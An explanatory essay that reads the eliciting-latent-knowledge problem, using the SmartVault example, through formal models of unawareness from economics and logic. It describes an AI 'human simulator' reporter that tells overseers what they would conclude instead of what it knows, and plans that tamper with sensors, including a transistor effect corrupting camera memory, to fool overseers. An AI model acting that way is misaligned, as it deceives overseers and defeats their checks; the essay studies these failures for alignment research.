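# Ontology identification in eliciting latent knowledge, read as an overseer's lack of concepts

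## The problem of an AI that knows more than its overseer can check

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows about the world, including facts that the people who train it cannot check for themselves. Christiano, Cotra and Xu set out the problem for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). One part of ELK is ontology identification. An ontology here is the set of variables or concepts in which an agent represents the world. A capable AI might predict events very well using variables that match nothing in a human's picture of those events. Somebody then has to work out which of its internal quantities, taken together, amount to "the diamond is in the room". Whether the human's position counts as unawareness, meaning that the human lacks a concept and not merely a piece of information, depends a good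 deal on the details of the set-up.

### The vault

The standard example is an imaginary building called the SmartVault. It holds a diamond and is full of sensors and actuators that can work together in complicated ways to stop thieves. The overseer is the person or team who trains the AI, asks it questions and judges its answers. The overseer can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to run the actuators, so they train an AI to do it.

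The core of that AI is a predictor, which takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show afterwards. People rate forecast footage, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search procedure runs through many action sequences and picks one whose forecast rates well. The design is attractive because nobody has to understand the chosen plan, and the best defence against a clever thief may be too intricate for a human to follow. But the search selects for footage that looks good, and the ratings can't be used to tell whether it looks good because the diamond is safe, because a fake is sitting on the pedestal, or because someone has tampered with the camera.

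Christiano and colleagues would install more cameras, but they do not want to depend on them, because extra sensors may stop helping once the plans become sophisticated enough. If the sensors do keep helping, that is a lucky fact about the systems of the day. The overseer would also have to keep adding sensors as their own security system's search found plans that get around them. Christiano and colleagues count even a guard who walks into the vault and writes a report as a sensor, because a sufficiently capable system could incapacitate the guard and forge the report.

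Their alternative is to question the predictor itself. Suppose a long, baffling sequence of actions will replace the diamond with a fake, and the predictor correctly forecasts that the screen will still show a diamond. To get the forecast right, the predictor presumably kept track of the swap somewhere in its computation, and in that sense it "knows" about the swap. If the overseer could ask "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and get an honest no, they could reject the plan without learning how the trick worked.

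### What is latent, and for whom

The real diamond's location is a latent variable, meaning one that someone infers rather than observes directly. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize ELK and define whether a variable is latent relative to a decision-maker. Variables the decision-maker can access immediately are observable, and all others are latent. Neptune was latent for the astronomers who inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and it became observable for Johann Galle when he pointed a telescope at it in 1846.

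An AI can know more than a human without having extra sensors. In another of their examples, a drone and its operator receive the same laser-ranging data. The operator cannot interpret the raw points, but the drone's model uses them to infer the shapes and distances of objects. ELK is concerned with variables that are latent for whoever is asking the questions, because an overseer cannot directly reward an answer for matching a fact they have no access to.

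To have something definite to reason about, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor works with a Bayes net. This is a graph of variables in which arrows run from "parents" to the variables that depend on them, together with probabilities saying how each variable depends on its parents. Multiplying those probabilities gives the probability of any complete state of the world:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

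The predictor sets the nodes for the earlier footage and the action sequence to their known values, computes the probabilities of all the other nodes' values given those, and outputs the result for the later footage. The overseer uses a different Bayes net to infer what happened from the actions and all the footage.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that no real neural network is this tidy. They argue that a predictor could work this way at least some of the time, and that it would be odd for a training method to succeed on messy predictors but fail on this simple one. If messiness makes any difference, they expect it to make honest reporting harder.

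### Two reporters with the same score

The overseer now adds a reporter, a part of the model that answers questions using the predictor's internal state. It is a second output head on the same network, so the two share all the computation used to work out what is happening. The obvious way to train the reporter is on easy cases. A weak AI runs the vault, its attempts at tampering are easy to spot, and people label what happened. The overseer hopes that a reporter that gets these cases right will also answer truthfully when people can no longer tell what happened.

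Suppose the predictor has one node for every position (x, y, z) in space, and each node's value is whatever is at that position. The overseer has a single node for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The two sets of variables look nothing alike, but a simple function connects them. It finds the position that holds the diamond and looks up which of the overseer's options that position falls under. A reporter that does this is a direct translator, which maps the AI's own beliefs into the overseer's concepts.

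The same training could produce a human simulator, a reporter that ignores the position nodes. It applies the overseer's style of inference to the footage *v* (seen and predicted) and the actions *a*, and outputs what a human would conclude. If *s* is the predictor's inferred state, the direct translator outputs *f*(*s*), where *f* is the look-up just described. The human simulator outputs the most probable location given *v* and *a* according to the overseer's Bayes net, so its answer leaves out everything the predictor worked out beyond the footage.

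| Situation | Where the diamond is | What the footage shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, quiet night | Inside the vault | Diamond on pedestal | Inside the vault | Inside the vault |
| Training, clumsy theft | In a robber's pack | Robber taking it | In a robber's pack | In a robber's pack |
| Deployment, theft with a convincing fake | In a robber's pack | Diamond on pedestal | In a robber's pack | Inside the vault |

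Only cases like those in the first two rows can contribute to the training score, and in those cases the two reporters give the same answers. They therefore have identical loss (the number that training tries to reduce), and it is not obvious which of them training would find. If the human labellers ever make a mistake, the human simulator gets a lower loss because it reproduces the mistake. Friedl and colleagues call their version the "evaluation simulator", because the evaluator need not be a person. They prove that training that does not favour one equally capable agent over another may produce it even when every training evaluation is correct. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still introduces ELK through the direct translator and the human simulator.

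The overseer in this example has the concepts they need, since any overseer understands positions in space and what it would mean for the diamond to be in a robber's pack. They lack only information, and the human simulator still misleads them. So ELK can be hard even when the overseer isn't missing a concept, though a missing concept may make it harder in other cases.

### The builder and the breaker

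Christiano and colleagues study the problem by playing a game on paper. A builder proposes a training strategy. A breaker then describes a possible world in which it might fail, including how the predictor works internally and how the humans who label the data reason. The builder describes the reporter they hope to get in that world, and the breaker describes a bad one that the strategy could produce instead. The builder can reply that the scenario is incoherent, or that training would produce the good reporter. If the reply fails, the builder needs a new strategy.

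The breaker wins the first round, which is the vault example with its two reporters. The breaker also wins the later rounds, in which the builder tries better-informed labellers and penalties on suspicious reporters. When the Alignment Research Center offered money for new ideas in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, it had a counterexample to every training strategy it had thought of.

The rules deliberately favour the breaker, since one coherent failure rules out a strategy, however improbable the world in which it occurs. One reason is the fear that a method that works on AI of roughly human ability might stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to develop another. Another is that checking a strategy against a simple imagined predictor takes far less time than building and testing it. Christiano put the chance that ELK is solvable in this worst-case sense at perhaps 50%.

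A solution also has to be competitive, meaning it can use only slightly more computation than training the same system without trying to make it honest. Otherwise the builder could propose centuries of study in which people, with help, come to understand everything the predictor does. Christiano and colleagues do not expect anyone to have that long, and if the safe version takes far more time or computation, someone will have a strong incentive to build the unsafe one.

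The breaker must also argue that the model understands the question, that the reporter's answer is plainly wrong about something concrete, and that the model knows better. To show that the model understands the question, it is enough to argue that it can predict how humans would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean. A thief who swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off with the original is a good example of a concrete event. A thief who replaces the diamond's carbon atoms one by one over many years is a poor one, because people could reasonably disagree about whether the diamond has gone. The clearest sign that the model knows better is that it correctly predicts the observable effects of an event while the reporter denies that the event happened.

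Christiano and colleagues describe signs that a model knows a fact, but they don't define knowledge. One such sign is a feature of the model's computation that reliably tracks the fact and, by doing so, helps the model predict well. Leaving knowledge undefined seems reasonable as long as every known strategy fails on cases nobody would dispute. They call the problem restricted to such cases the "narrow" version of ELK, which asks only for unambiguous answers to questions the overseer already understands.

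### Where ontology identification comes from

In ELK, Christiano and colleagues used "ontology identification" to mean the case where the predictor does probabilistic inference in a model that somehow corresponds to the human's, and the main difficulty is finding the correspondence. They distinguished this from learned optimization, where training produces a predictor that itself contains learning or goal-seeking processes. They doubted that anyone could draw a sharp line between the two, and they could not say whether ontology identification was 50% or 5% of the remaining problem. The Alignment Research Center's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, described the mapping between the AI's model and the human's as the core difficulty, with fewer qualifications.

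The problem is older than ELK and began as a problem about goals. For example, an agent might have to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, using a model of the world that defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic and may not appear at all, it is unclear what it should do. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis, and Christiano and colleagues know of no earlier write-up of the problem.

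De Blanc also proposed a repair, which is to find a map φ from the states of the new model to the states of the old one that lets each model stand in for the other as accurately as possible when predicting the results of actions. If *U* is the old goal, expressed as a number for each old state, then *U*(φ(*state*)) gives a number for each new state. He tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor with four places and discovers that there are five. The best map his program found sent the new right-hand end to the old one and divided the middle place about equally between the two old interior places, so the agent's goal was still to stand at the right-hand end. He acknowledged that the method was ad hoc and needed too much computation for large models.

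Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, listed the problem as "ontology identification" in the research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The problem is how to take goals stated in one ontology and locate that ontology inside a given model of the world. Their example was diamond. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, turned this into the challenge of describing a program that would, with practically unlimited computing power, make as much diamond as possible. Diamond was chosen because it has a crisp definition (carbon atoms, each bonded to exactly four others), so the difficulty can't be due to the vagueness of human values.

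Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online reference on AI alignment, separates two obstacles that the diamond challenge combines. The first is that the programmers may not know what diamonds ultimately consist of, because new physics could change the answer. The second is that they may know exactly what diamonds are and still be unable to find them in the AI's representation. Only the second obstacle carries over to the vault. It is also likely to come up sooner, because an AI could find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers any new physics.

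John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* applies the same worry to human values. People want others to be happy, not just to look happy, so what they value depends on latent variables in their own model of the world. Those variables may not correspond to anything in an AI's model, or even to anything real. For example, someone might care about the happiness of ghosts. Christiano and colleagues consider this essentially the same problem as ontology identification. Friedl and colleagues leave the problem out of their theorems by assuming that the AI and the world share one set of variables, and they admit that without this assumption even defining an honest answer may be hard.

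### Kinds of mismatch

An ontology mismatch exists when the AI's variables do not correspond in any simple way to the overseer's. In the textbook example, the two use different physics. The human might use rigid bodies and fluids while the AI uses atoms, or the human might use the standard model of particle physics while the AI uses vibrating strings. Christiano and colleagues find this example useful as an illustration but think it is unlikely to happen. If it did, they suspect ordinary science would handle it unusually well.

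The AI's concepts might instead be higher-level than the human's. Christiano and colleagues imagine a model that makes long-range forecasts from alien principles about memes and sociology, without referring to what any individual believes or wants. Here the AI also lacks some concepts, since its variables don't include the individual people the overseer cares about. A translation should still exist, because such a model ought to be good at predicting what individual people say.

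Christiano and colleagues worried most about a mismatch between human and AI concepts that is too messy to describe as one set being higher-level or lower-level than the other. In that case, humans might not recognise the model's working parts as abstractions at all. They argued for this more by example than by proof. Researchers who looked inside the large language models of 2021 recognised some structures but could not recognise a great deal of what they found. Christiano and colleagues allowed that such models might mostly use human concepts that nobody had located yet. They also thought it possible that models would become harder to understand as they improved, in which case it would be less and less clear whether a model's words explained its own beliefs or only predicted what a human would say.

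## What it means to lack a concept

*Awareness* (Schipper, 2014) surveys research on unawareness by economists, computer scientists and logicians. Computer scientists took up the subject in the 1980s to model reasoners who miss many consequences of what they believe. Economists had the narrower aim of modeling agents who make no mistakes about anything they can think of but cannot think of everything, so that they could separate the effects of a missing concept from those of poor reasoning.

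### Not knowing, ruling out and not conceiving

Suppose someone is thinking of buying shares in a small firm that a former customer may be about to sue. If she knows a lawsuit is possible and puts its chance at 30%, she is uncertain. If she has considered a lawsuit and is sure it won't happen, she gives it a probability of zero. If the idea of a lawsuit is absent from her thinking, she is unaware of it and gives it no probability, not even zero.

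Unawareness also differs from difficulty in assigning probabilities. In *Unawareness*, Schipper (2014) adds it to the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk and ambiguity. Under risk, a person can list the relevant possibilities and assign each a probability. Under ambiguity, she can list them but struggles to assign probabilities. Under unawareness, her list is incomplete.

In most models, awareness is symmetric, meaning anyone who can think of a firm being sued can also think of it not being sued. Knowledge isn't symmetric, since nobody can know both that the firm will be sued and that it won't. So in these models a person is aware of a question, such as whether the firm will be sued, rather than of a particular answer.

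The buyer presumably knows what a lawsuit is and has just failed to think of one here. Elliott (2018), in *Unawareness and Implicit Belief*, separates four things that researchers have meant by awareness of a possibility: being able to entertain it, consciously attending to it, having taken it into account in one's reasoning, and being able to derive it within a given time. He uses the word in the first sense, which depends on having the right concepts. His example is Iggy, who belongs to an isolated jungle tribe and has no concept of a kangaroo. Iggy neither believes nor disbelieves that the eastern grey kangaroo lives as far north as Cape York. He hasn't suspended judgement either, because he can't form the thought.

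In most of these models, a person is aware of a complex proposition exactly when she is aware of every simple proposition in it. Schipper admits that this assumption is not innocent, because people sometimes fail to connect thoughts that they can have one at a time. Elliott accepts that Iggy counts as aware of a proposition even if the sentence for it is too long for any human brain to hold, as long as he has the concepts that make it up. Under this definition, a person can be aware of a proposition that is far too complicated for her to follow.

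### A test by betting

Schipper (2011), in *Preference-Based Unawareness*, looks at people's choices for the difference between being unaware of an event and being sure it won't happen. Suppose one contract pays $100 if the firm is sued, and another pays $100 if it isn't. If the buyer cares only about average winnings and puts the chance of a lawsuit at 30%, she values the contracts at $30 and $70. If she is sure there will be no lawsuit, she values them at $0 and $100, so she is willing to bet against the lawsuit. If she is unaware of the lawsuit, neither condition means anything to her.

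Decision theorists call an event null for a person if changing what a contract pays in that event never affects the person's preferences. If someone assigns the lawsuit zero probability, the lawsuit is null but its absence is not. If someone is unaware of the lawsuit, both are null, and Schipper uses this pattern of preferences to identify unawareness.

The test is awkward to run because explaining the bet to the buyer also tells her about the lawsuit. This causes awareness growth, the change in an agent's beliefs when it acquires a concept it lacked. Schipper's formal version avoids this by treating an option as a label, such as "buy the firm", whose consequences the buyer may perceive only in part. The conditions about lawsuits are in the fine print of the purchase agreement, and the test is whether changing them would change her choice.

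The standard model of uncertainty cannot represent a buyer who is unaware of lawsuits. It has a single set of states, each a complete description of how things might be, and a contract pays some amount in each state. The firm is sued in some of the states and not in the others. Suppose both events are null for the buyer, so that changing a contract's payments in either one makes no difference to her. Any contract can be turned into any other by replacing its payments first in the states with a lawsuit and then in the remaining states. Neither change matters to her, so she must be indifferent between any two contracts, including one that always pays $100 and one that never pays anything.

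### The impossibility theorem

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) proved a more general result about knowledge in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*. Let *S* be the set of all states. An event *E* is the set of states in which something is true, and ¬*E* is the rest of *S*. *K*(*E*) is the set of states in which the agent knows *E*, and *U*(*E*) is the set in which she is unaware of it. Both are events, so *K* and *U* apply to them too. For example, *K*(*U*(*E*)) is the event that she knows she is unaware of *E*.

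The theorem uses three axioms about unawareness:

- Plausibility: *U*(*E*) ⊆ ¬*K*(*E*) ∩ ¬*K*(¬*K*(*E*)). Someone who is unaware of an event doesn't know it, and doesn't know that she doesn't know it.
- KU introspection: *K*(*U*(*E*)) = ∅. Nobody knows, of a particular event, that she is unaware of it.
- AU introspection: *U*(*E*) ⊆ *U*(*U*(*E*)). Someone who is unaware of an event is also unaware of her unawareness of it.

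It also needs a condition on knowledge called necessitation, *K*(*S*) = *S*. In every state, the agent knows the event that is true in all states. Standard models of knowledge and of probabilistic belief all satisfy this condition. The proof takes one line:

*U*(*E*) ⊆ *U*(*U*(*E*)) ⊆ ¬*K*(¬*K*(*U*(*E*))) = ¬*K*(*S*) = ¬*S* = ∅

Suppose that in some state the buyer is unaware of the lawsuit. By AU introspection, she is also unaware of her unawareness. By plausibility, she then doesn't know that she doesn't know of her unawareness. But by KU introspection, she doesn't know of her unawareness in any state, so "she doesn't know of her unawareness" is *S*, the event that holds in every state. By necessitation she knows *S*, which means she does know that she doesn't know of her unawareness. This is a contradiction, so no such state exists.

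The proof assumes nothing else about how knowledge works. It doesn't help much to weaken the assumptions about knowledge so that an agent can be ignorant of her own ignorance, as an earlier proposal did. As Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004) report in *Interactive Unawareness*, an agent in such a model who is unaware of even one thing must be unaware of everything and know nothing.

Schipper attributes the problem to necessitation. One way to describe *S* is "the firm will be sued or it won't", and a person who has never thought of lawsuits doesn't know even that. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, concludes that necessitation is the wrong condition for an unaware agent. He keeps the single set of states but revises the condition to allow unawareness. Elliott also defends models with a single set of possible worlds, and argues that the force of the theorem depends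 on what the model is meant to represent and on how finely one distinguishes the contents of thoughts.

Fagin and Halpern's older approach, published in 1988, keeps the single set of states but attaches to each state a list of the sentences the agent is aware of. The agent implicitly knows a sentence if it is true in all the states compatible with her information, and explicitly knows it if it is also on her list. The theorem doesn't apply, because two sentences can be true in exactly the same states while only one is on the list.

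Schipper finds it hard to make sense of implicit knowledge in someone who lacks the concepts. It would be like saying that Isaac Newton knew the theory of relativity but wasn't aware of it. Elliott is more sympathetic to a related idea, that in a broad sense a person's beliefs contain all the information that follows from them. Someone with more concepts could draw that information out, but the person herself can't use the part that requires concepts she lacks, however well she reasons.

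### A separate space for each vocabulary

Heifetz and colleagues replaced the single set of states with several, one for each vocabulary in which someone might describe the world. (The journal version of their paper appeared in 2006.) Their example has two people, the owner of a firm and a potential buyer. The owner is aware that someone may sue the firm but doesn't know whether it will happen. He is unaware that the firm's product may turn out to have a valuable new use. The buyer is aware of the possible new use, doesn't know whether anyone will discover it, and is unaware of the lawsuit. Writing N for the new use and L for the lawsuit, the model has nine states in four spaces:

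| Space | What its vocabulary covers | States |
|---|---|---|
| Full | New use and lawsuit | (N, L), (N, not L), (not N, L), (not N, not L) |
| New use | New use only | (N), (not N) |
| Lawsuit | Lawsuit only | (L), (not L) |
| Blank | Neither | |

The spaces are disjoint, so (N) is a different state from (N, L). They are also partially ordered by richness, meaning what their states can describe. The full space is the richest, the blank space is the poorest, and neither of the two middle spaces is richer than the other. The order forms a lattice, so any group of spaces has a least rich space that can describe everything they can, and a richest space that can describe only what all of them can.

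A projection is a map that sends each state in a richer space to its description in a poorer one by erasing whatever the poorer vocabulary can't express. For example, (N, not L) projects to (N) in the new-use space and to (not L) in the lawsuit space. Projections are surjective, so every state in the poorer space is the projection of at least one richer state. They must also be consistent with each other, so that erasing N and then L gives the same result as erasing both at once. A projection doesn't uniquely determine the richer state it came from, since both (N, L) and (N, not L) project to (N).

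An event consists of a set of states in one space, called its base space, and every richer state that projects into that set. The event "lawsuit" has the lawsuit space as its base space and contains (L), (N, L) and (not N, L). Its negation contains (not L), (N, not L) and (not N, not L). The remaining states, which are (N), (not N) and the state that mentions neither N nor L, belong to neither event because their vocabulary has no term for the lawsuit. This is the main difference from the standard model, where every state belongs either to an event or to its negation.

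At each state *ω*, an agent has a set Π(*ω*) of states that she considers possible. They all lie in a single space, which may be poorer than the space of *ω* but never richer. Let *X*(*E*) be the set of all states in the base space of *E* or in any richer space, which are the states whose vocabulary can express *E*. Knowledge, awareness and unawareness are then

*K*(*E*) = {*ω* : Π(*ω*) ⊆ *E*}

*A*(*E*) = {*ω* : Π(*ω*) ⊆ *X*(*E*)}

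*U*(*E*) = ¬*A*(*E*)

(If no state satisfies the condition for *K*(*E*) or *A*(*E*), the result is an empty event with the same base space as *E*.)

At each of the four states in the full space, the owner considers two states possible, (L) and (not L). Both can express the lawsuit, so he is aware of it, but only one belongs to the event "lawsuit", so he doesn't know whether it will happen. Neither can express the new use, so he is unaware of it. The buyer considers (N) and (not N) possible, so she is aware of the new use but doesn't know whether it exists, and she is unaware of the lawsuit.

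The spaces also determine what the owner and the buyer think about each other. In both states that the owner considers possible, the buyer considers only one state possible, and that state describes neither the lawsuit nor the new use. The owner therefore knows that she is unaware of the lawsuit, but he also pictures her as thinking about neither issue, when she is in fact thinking about the new use. She makes the same mistake about him, since he is thinking about the lawsuit.

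All three axioms about unawareness hold in this model in some form, and so does necessitation for the set of all nine states. The proof of the theorem breaks down near the end. The agent still never knows that she is unaware of *E*, but the negation of that impossible event is now *X*(*E*) and not the set of all states. She knows *X*(*E*) only if she is aware of *E*. The chain becomes

*U*(*E*) ⊆ *U*(*U*(*E*)) ⊆ ¬*K*(¬*K*(*U*(*E*))) = ¬*K*(*X*(*E*)) = ¬*A*(*E*) = *U*(*E*)

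which is true but no longer a problem.

Differences in awareness can also affect behaviour. Suppose a share is worth $100 now, a lawsuit would reduce its value by $20, and a new use would add $20. The owner is aware only of the possible lawsuit, and the buyer only of the possible new use. If each gives the event they are aware of a 50% chance, the owner values the share at $90 and the buyer values it at $110. Both are glad to trade at $100, and each believes the other is indifferent. Standard theorems rule out this kind of trade between people who are aware of the same things and start from the same probabilities.

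However, even a small transaction cost can undo this result. If the buyer had to pay a tax of $1 per share, the owner would know that she strictly prefers to buy, so he could no longer explain her offer by supposing that she thinks the firm is an ordinary one worth $100. Schipper's survey reports a theorem that, under a suitable shared starting probability, two people cannot both strictly prefer to trade while it is common certainty between them that they do.

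### Knowing that something is missing

KU introspection implies that the buyer can't know that she is unaware of the lawsuit. But she can still know that there is something she is unaware of, which researchers call awareness of unawareness. For example, a family doctor who has never heard of a particular disease may still refer a patient to a specialist, because she believes that specialists know of diseases she has never thought about.

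The model with four spaces can't represent the doctor's thought without an addition. Schipper (2022), in *Interactive Awareness of Unawareness*, adds a "domain of discourse" to each state, which contains every event that the state's vocabulary can express and may contain others. His example is a German who hears an Inuit speaker mention "muruaneq", a kind of soft, deep snow. The German can't tell what would make the statement true or false, but he realises that there is something he hasn't understood.

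With the larger domain, an agent can know that there might be some *x* she is unaware of, even though she can never know that she is unaware of a particular event *E* (*K*(*U*(*E*)) is empty for every *E*). The standard axioms for knowledge and unawareness still hold.

Other researchers have found this kind of thought difficult to model. In an early system by Halpern and Rêgo, an agent could not be unsure whether she was aware of everything, a limitation they later fixed. A simpler method adds statements such as "the specialist is aware of everything the doctor is aware of". This is enough to describe the referral but not to express more detailed claims, such as that the specialist is aware of exactly one thing that the doctor isn't. A suspicion that something is missing can also change what people do. Board and Chung proved that speculative trade disappears if traders always consider it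 possible that they are unaware of something.

### Partial states

Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, goes back to a single set of states but lets some of them be incomplete, settling some questions and leaving others open. One state refines another if it settles at least everything the other settles. In a standard example, Sherlock Holmes's assistant, Dr Watson, hears the dog if it barks, and so knows that it barked. If the dog is quiet, the question of whether it barked doesn't occur to him. The model has a state *b* in which the dog barks, a state *q* in which it is quiet, and a state *m* that leaves the matter open. Both *b* and *q* refine *m*.

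An event that holds in a state must also hold in every refinement of that state. If a state doesn't settle that an event holds, some refinement of that state must settle that the event doesn't hold. The negation of an event contains the states that have no refinement in the event. "The dog barks" is therefore {*b*}, its negation is {*q*}, and *m* belongs to neither.

Holliday then specifies, for each state, which states the agent can entertain. In *b*, Watson can entertain all three. In *q* and in *m*, he can entertain only *m*. To be aware of an event, the agent must be able to distinguish it from its negation, starting from any state she can entertain. That is, she must also be able to entertain the least specific refinements of that state in which the event holds, and the least specific ones in which its negation holds. The same must be true in every refinement of the state she is actually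 in. When the dog is quiet, Watson can entertain *m* but not *b* or *q*, so he is unaware of the barking. He is also unaware of his unawareness.

This model keeps necessitation and gives up part of plausibility. In all three states, Watson doesn't know that he is unaware of the barking. The event that he doesn't know this is therefore the set of all states, which he knows by necessitation. So when the dog is quiet, Watson is unaware of his unawareness and yet knows that he doesn't know of it, which plausibility forbids.

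Holliday argues that this is harmless, because an event is only a set of states and has no grammatical structure. Watson can know the event that is true in every state by knowing that it is either raining or not raining, without thinking about dogs. Similarly, a student can think of a number without thinking of all the other numbers that could be used to calculate it. Under Holliday's replacement axiom, an agent who is unaware of an event still cannot know it. She also cannot know that she doesn't know it, unless "she doesn't know it" is true in every state.

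Which axiom to give up therefore depends on what people are aware of. If they are aware of sentences, plausibility is hard to deny and necessitation looks wrong, because some sentences true in every state contain unfamiliar words. If they are aware of sets of states, necessitation is harmless and plausibility is too strong.

Another reason Holliday departs from Heifetz and colleagues is that their model equates being aware of an event with either knowing it or knowing that one doesn't know it. An investor might believe he knows that a firm is profitable when it is losing money and hiding the losses through fraud. He doesn't know that the firm is profitable, because it isn't, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know. Their definition therefore counts him as unaware of the firm's profitability, even though he is thinking about it. In Holliday's model, awareness does not depend on knowledge.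 The investor can be aware of the firm's profitability and wrong about it, and he can be wrong because he is unaware of the kind of fraud the firm is committing.

### How the vocabularies fit together

The standard model has only one vocabulary, and everyone has all of it. Fagin and Halpern give the complete vocabulary to the analyst who builds the model and a subset of it to each agent. An agent who saw the whole model would become aware of whatever she had been missing, so she couldn't use the model to describe her own situation.

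Heifetz and colleagues assume that whenever one vocabulary is richer than another, each state in the richer one has exactly one description in the poorer one, which can be found by erasing details. They also assume that any two vocabularies are covered by a third, even if they have nothing in common, like those of the owner and the buyer. Schipper's extension lets people refer to events that their own vocabulary can't express, without changing how states in a richer vocabulary are projected onto a poorer one.

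Holliday's model has a single set of states, ordered by refinement, instead of separate vocabularies. A person can entertain some of these states and is aware of some of the events. If she is aware of certain events, she is also aware of any event built from them with "and", "or" and "not". Having one concept doesn't guarantee having another that follows from it logically. For example, someone can be aware that two players will reach a Nash equilibrium without having the concept of a correlated equilibrium, even though every Nash equilibrium is one. In the model of Heifetz and colleagues, by contrast, being aware of a conjunction always means being aware of each of its parts.

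In all these models, a person who lacks a concept has only part of a fuller description of the world, or a coarser version of it. Even when two people each lack some of the other's concepts, the model contains a description that covers everything either of them can express.

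## Ontology mismatch read as a missing vocabulary

An overseer who lacks one of the AI's concepts seems to be in the same position as the buyer who has never thought of a lawsuit. The direct translator works like a projection from the AI's richer vocabulary to the overseer's poorer one. Schipper uses the word "translate" for what projections do.

Several authors have come close to this reading. Christiano and colleagues say they are mostly concerned with models that reflect reality in a useful way but that people lack the language to discuss easily. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) goes further and treats understanding and controlling AI as a problem of communicating concepts between humans and machines. It proposes coining new words for human and machine concepts. It also warns that researchers are biased towards seeing human-like things in artificial networks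 because they want to find them.

Friedl and colleagues suggest relaxing their assumption of shared variables by using the framework in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025). In that framework, each agent has its own model of the situation and its own beliefs about everyone else's models. In the paper's example, people are testing whether an AI is honest, while the AI believes they are testing it for dangerous capabilities. But all agents assign probabilities over the same set of models. The framework would therefore have to represent someone who had never thought of a variable as giving zero probability to every model containing it, which makes it hard to distinguish ruling something out from failing to conceive of it.

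Economists and logicians developed the theory of unawareness to distinguish those two, but they had traders and game players in mind. Applying it to the vault is an inference from two separate literatures. AI researchers also use the word "unaware" more loosely. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), for instance, an "unaware" human is one who ignores the AI's choice of action when making her own, whether or not she lacks a concept.

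### The transistor attack

The best example for the unawareness reading is an attack that Christiano and colleagues describe. In it, the AI that runs the vault knows that transistors can corrupt a computer's memory under conditions that look harmless to a person, because of physical principles that people don't understand. This fact is completely missing from the overseer's model. If the AI's plan corrupts the camera's memory this way, the screen shows a diamond on the pedestal whether or not one is there. A human running the vault could hardly have supplied a training example of this. They would probably find such a sequence of actions only by luck, and they would be as surprised as anyone watching.

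Three variables are enough to write this down. *D* is whether the diamond is safe or gone, *T* is whether the transistor effect occurs, and *F* is whether the footage is clean, meaning that it shows the diamond in place. The AI's states specify all three. The overseer's states specify only *D* and *F*. The projection erases *T*:

*r*(*D*, *T*, *F*) = (*D*, *F*)

It sends the AI's eight states to the overseer's four, two to one.

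Christiano and colleagues attach no numbers to the attack, so the ones here are only an illustration. Suppose that before seeing the footage the overseer puts the chance of theft at 0.5. They expect clean footage whenever the diamond is safe, and they think a theft would leave a false but clean picture 1 time in 10,000. When the footage is clean, Bayes' rule gives

P(safe | clean) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.9999

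After examining the plan, the AI puts the odds of theft at 10 to 1 and the chance of the transistor effect at 0.9. For simplicity, it treats the two as independent. If the effect occurs, the footage is clean whatever happens to the diamond. If it doesn't, the AI trusts the camera as much as the overseer does. Given clean footage, the AI's probabilities are as follows.

| State in the AI's vocabulary | AI's probability | Same state after the projection |
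|---|---|---|
| Safe, effect occurs | 0.09 | Safe |
| Safe, no effect | 0.01 | Safe |
| Gone, effect occurs | 0.90 | Gone |
| Gone, no effect | 0.00001 | Gone |

The direct translator adds up the rows with the same projection and reports a probability of 0.1 that the diamond is safe. The human simulator applies the overseer's model to the footage and reports 0.9999.

Schipper's betting test confirms that the overseer is unaware of the transistor effect and fully aware of the diamond. If a contract's fine print makes the payment depend on *T*, the effect and its absence are both null for the overseer, which is the mark of unawareness. But a contract that pays $100 if the diamond is safe is worth $99.99 to them, and one that pays $100 if it is gone is worth about a cent.

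### Confident error

The overseer understands the question of whether the diamond is in the room, but lacks the concept of the mechanism that makes the footage misleading. Christiano and colleagues make much the same distinction when they note that people may be unable to follow the events leading up to a theft and still easily understand that the diamond is not in the room. An overseer with no concept of a diamond would have no opinion about where it was, just as Elliott's Iggy has no opinion about kangaroos. An overseer who is unaware of the mechanism says that the diamond is in the room, with a confidence of 0.9999, instead of staying silent or saying they are unsure.

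Game theorists met the same pattern when they modeled players who are unaware of some moves. Normally a player's information set contains the situations she can't tell apart, and she considers all of them possible. *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) defines the set by the signals the player has received and drops the assumption that she considers every situation in it possible, because some of them may involve moves she has never thought of. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and Bob doesn't know that defecting is an option. After Alice's first move, which he can't see, his information set still contains the history in which she defected, but he can't consider that history possible. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) makes the same point and adds the everyday case of a typist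 who presses the wrong keys, triggers a shortcut she has never heard of, and carries on without noticing.

The overseer's clean footage fits several histories too, including the one where the transistors corrupted the camera's memory. The overseer spreads all of their probability over the others, and nothing prompts them to look further. They are like a player in one of Holliday's examples, who can reason about two of her opponent's moves as well as anyone but never suspects there is a third.

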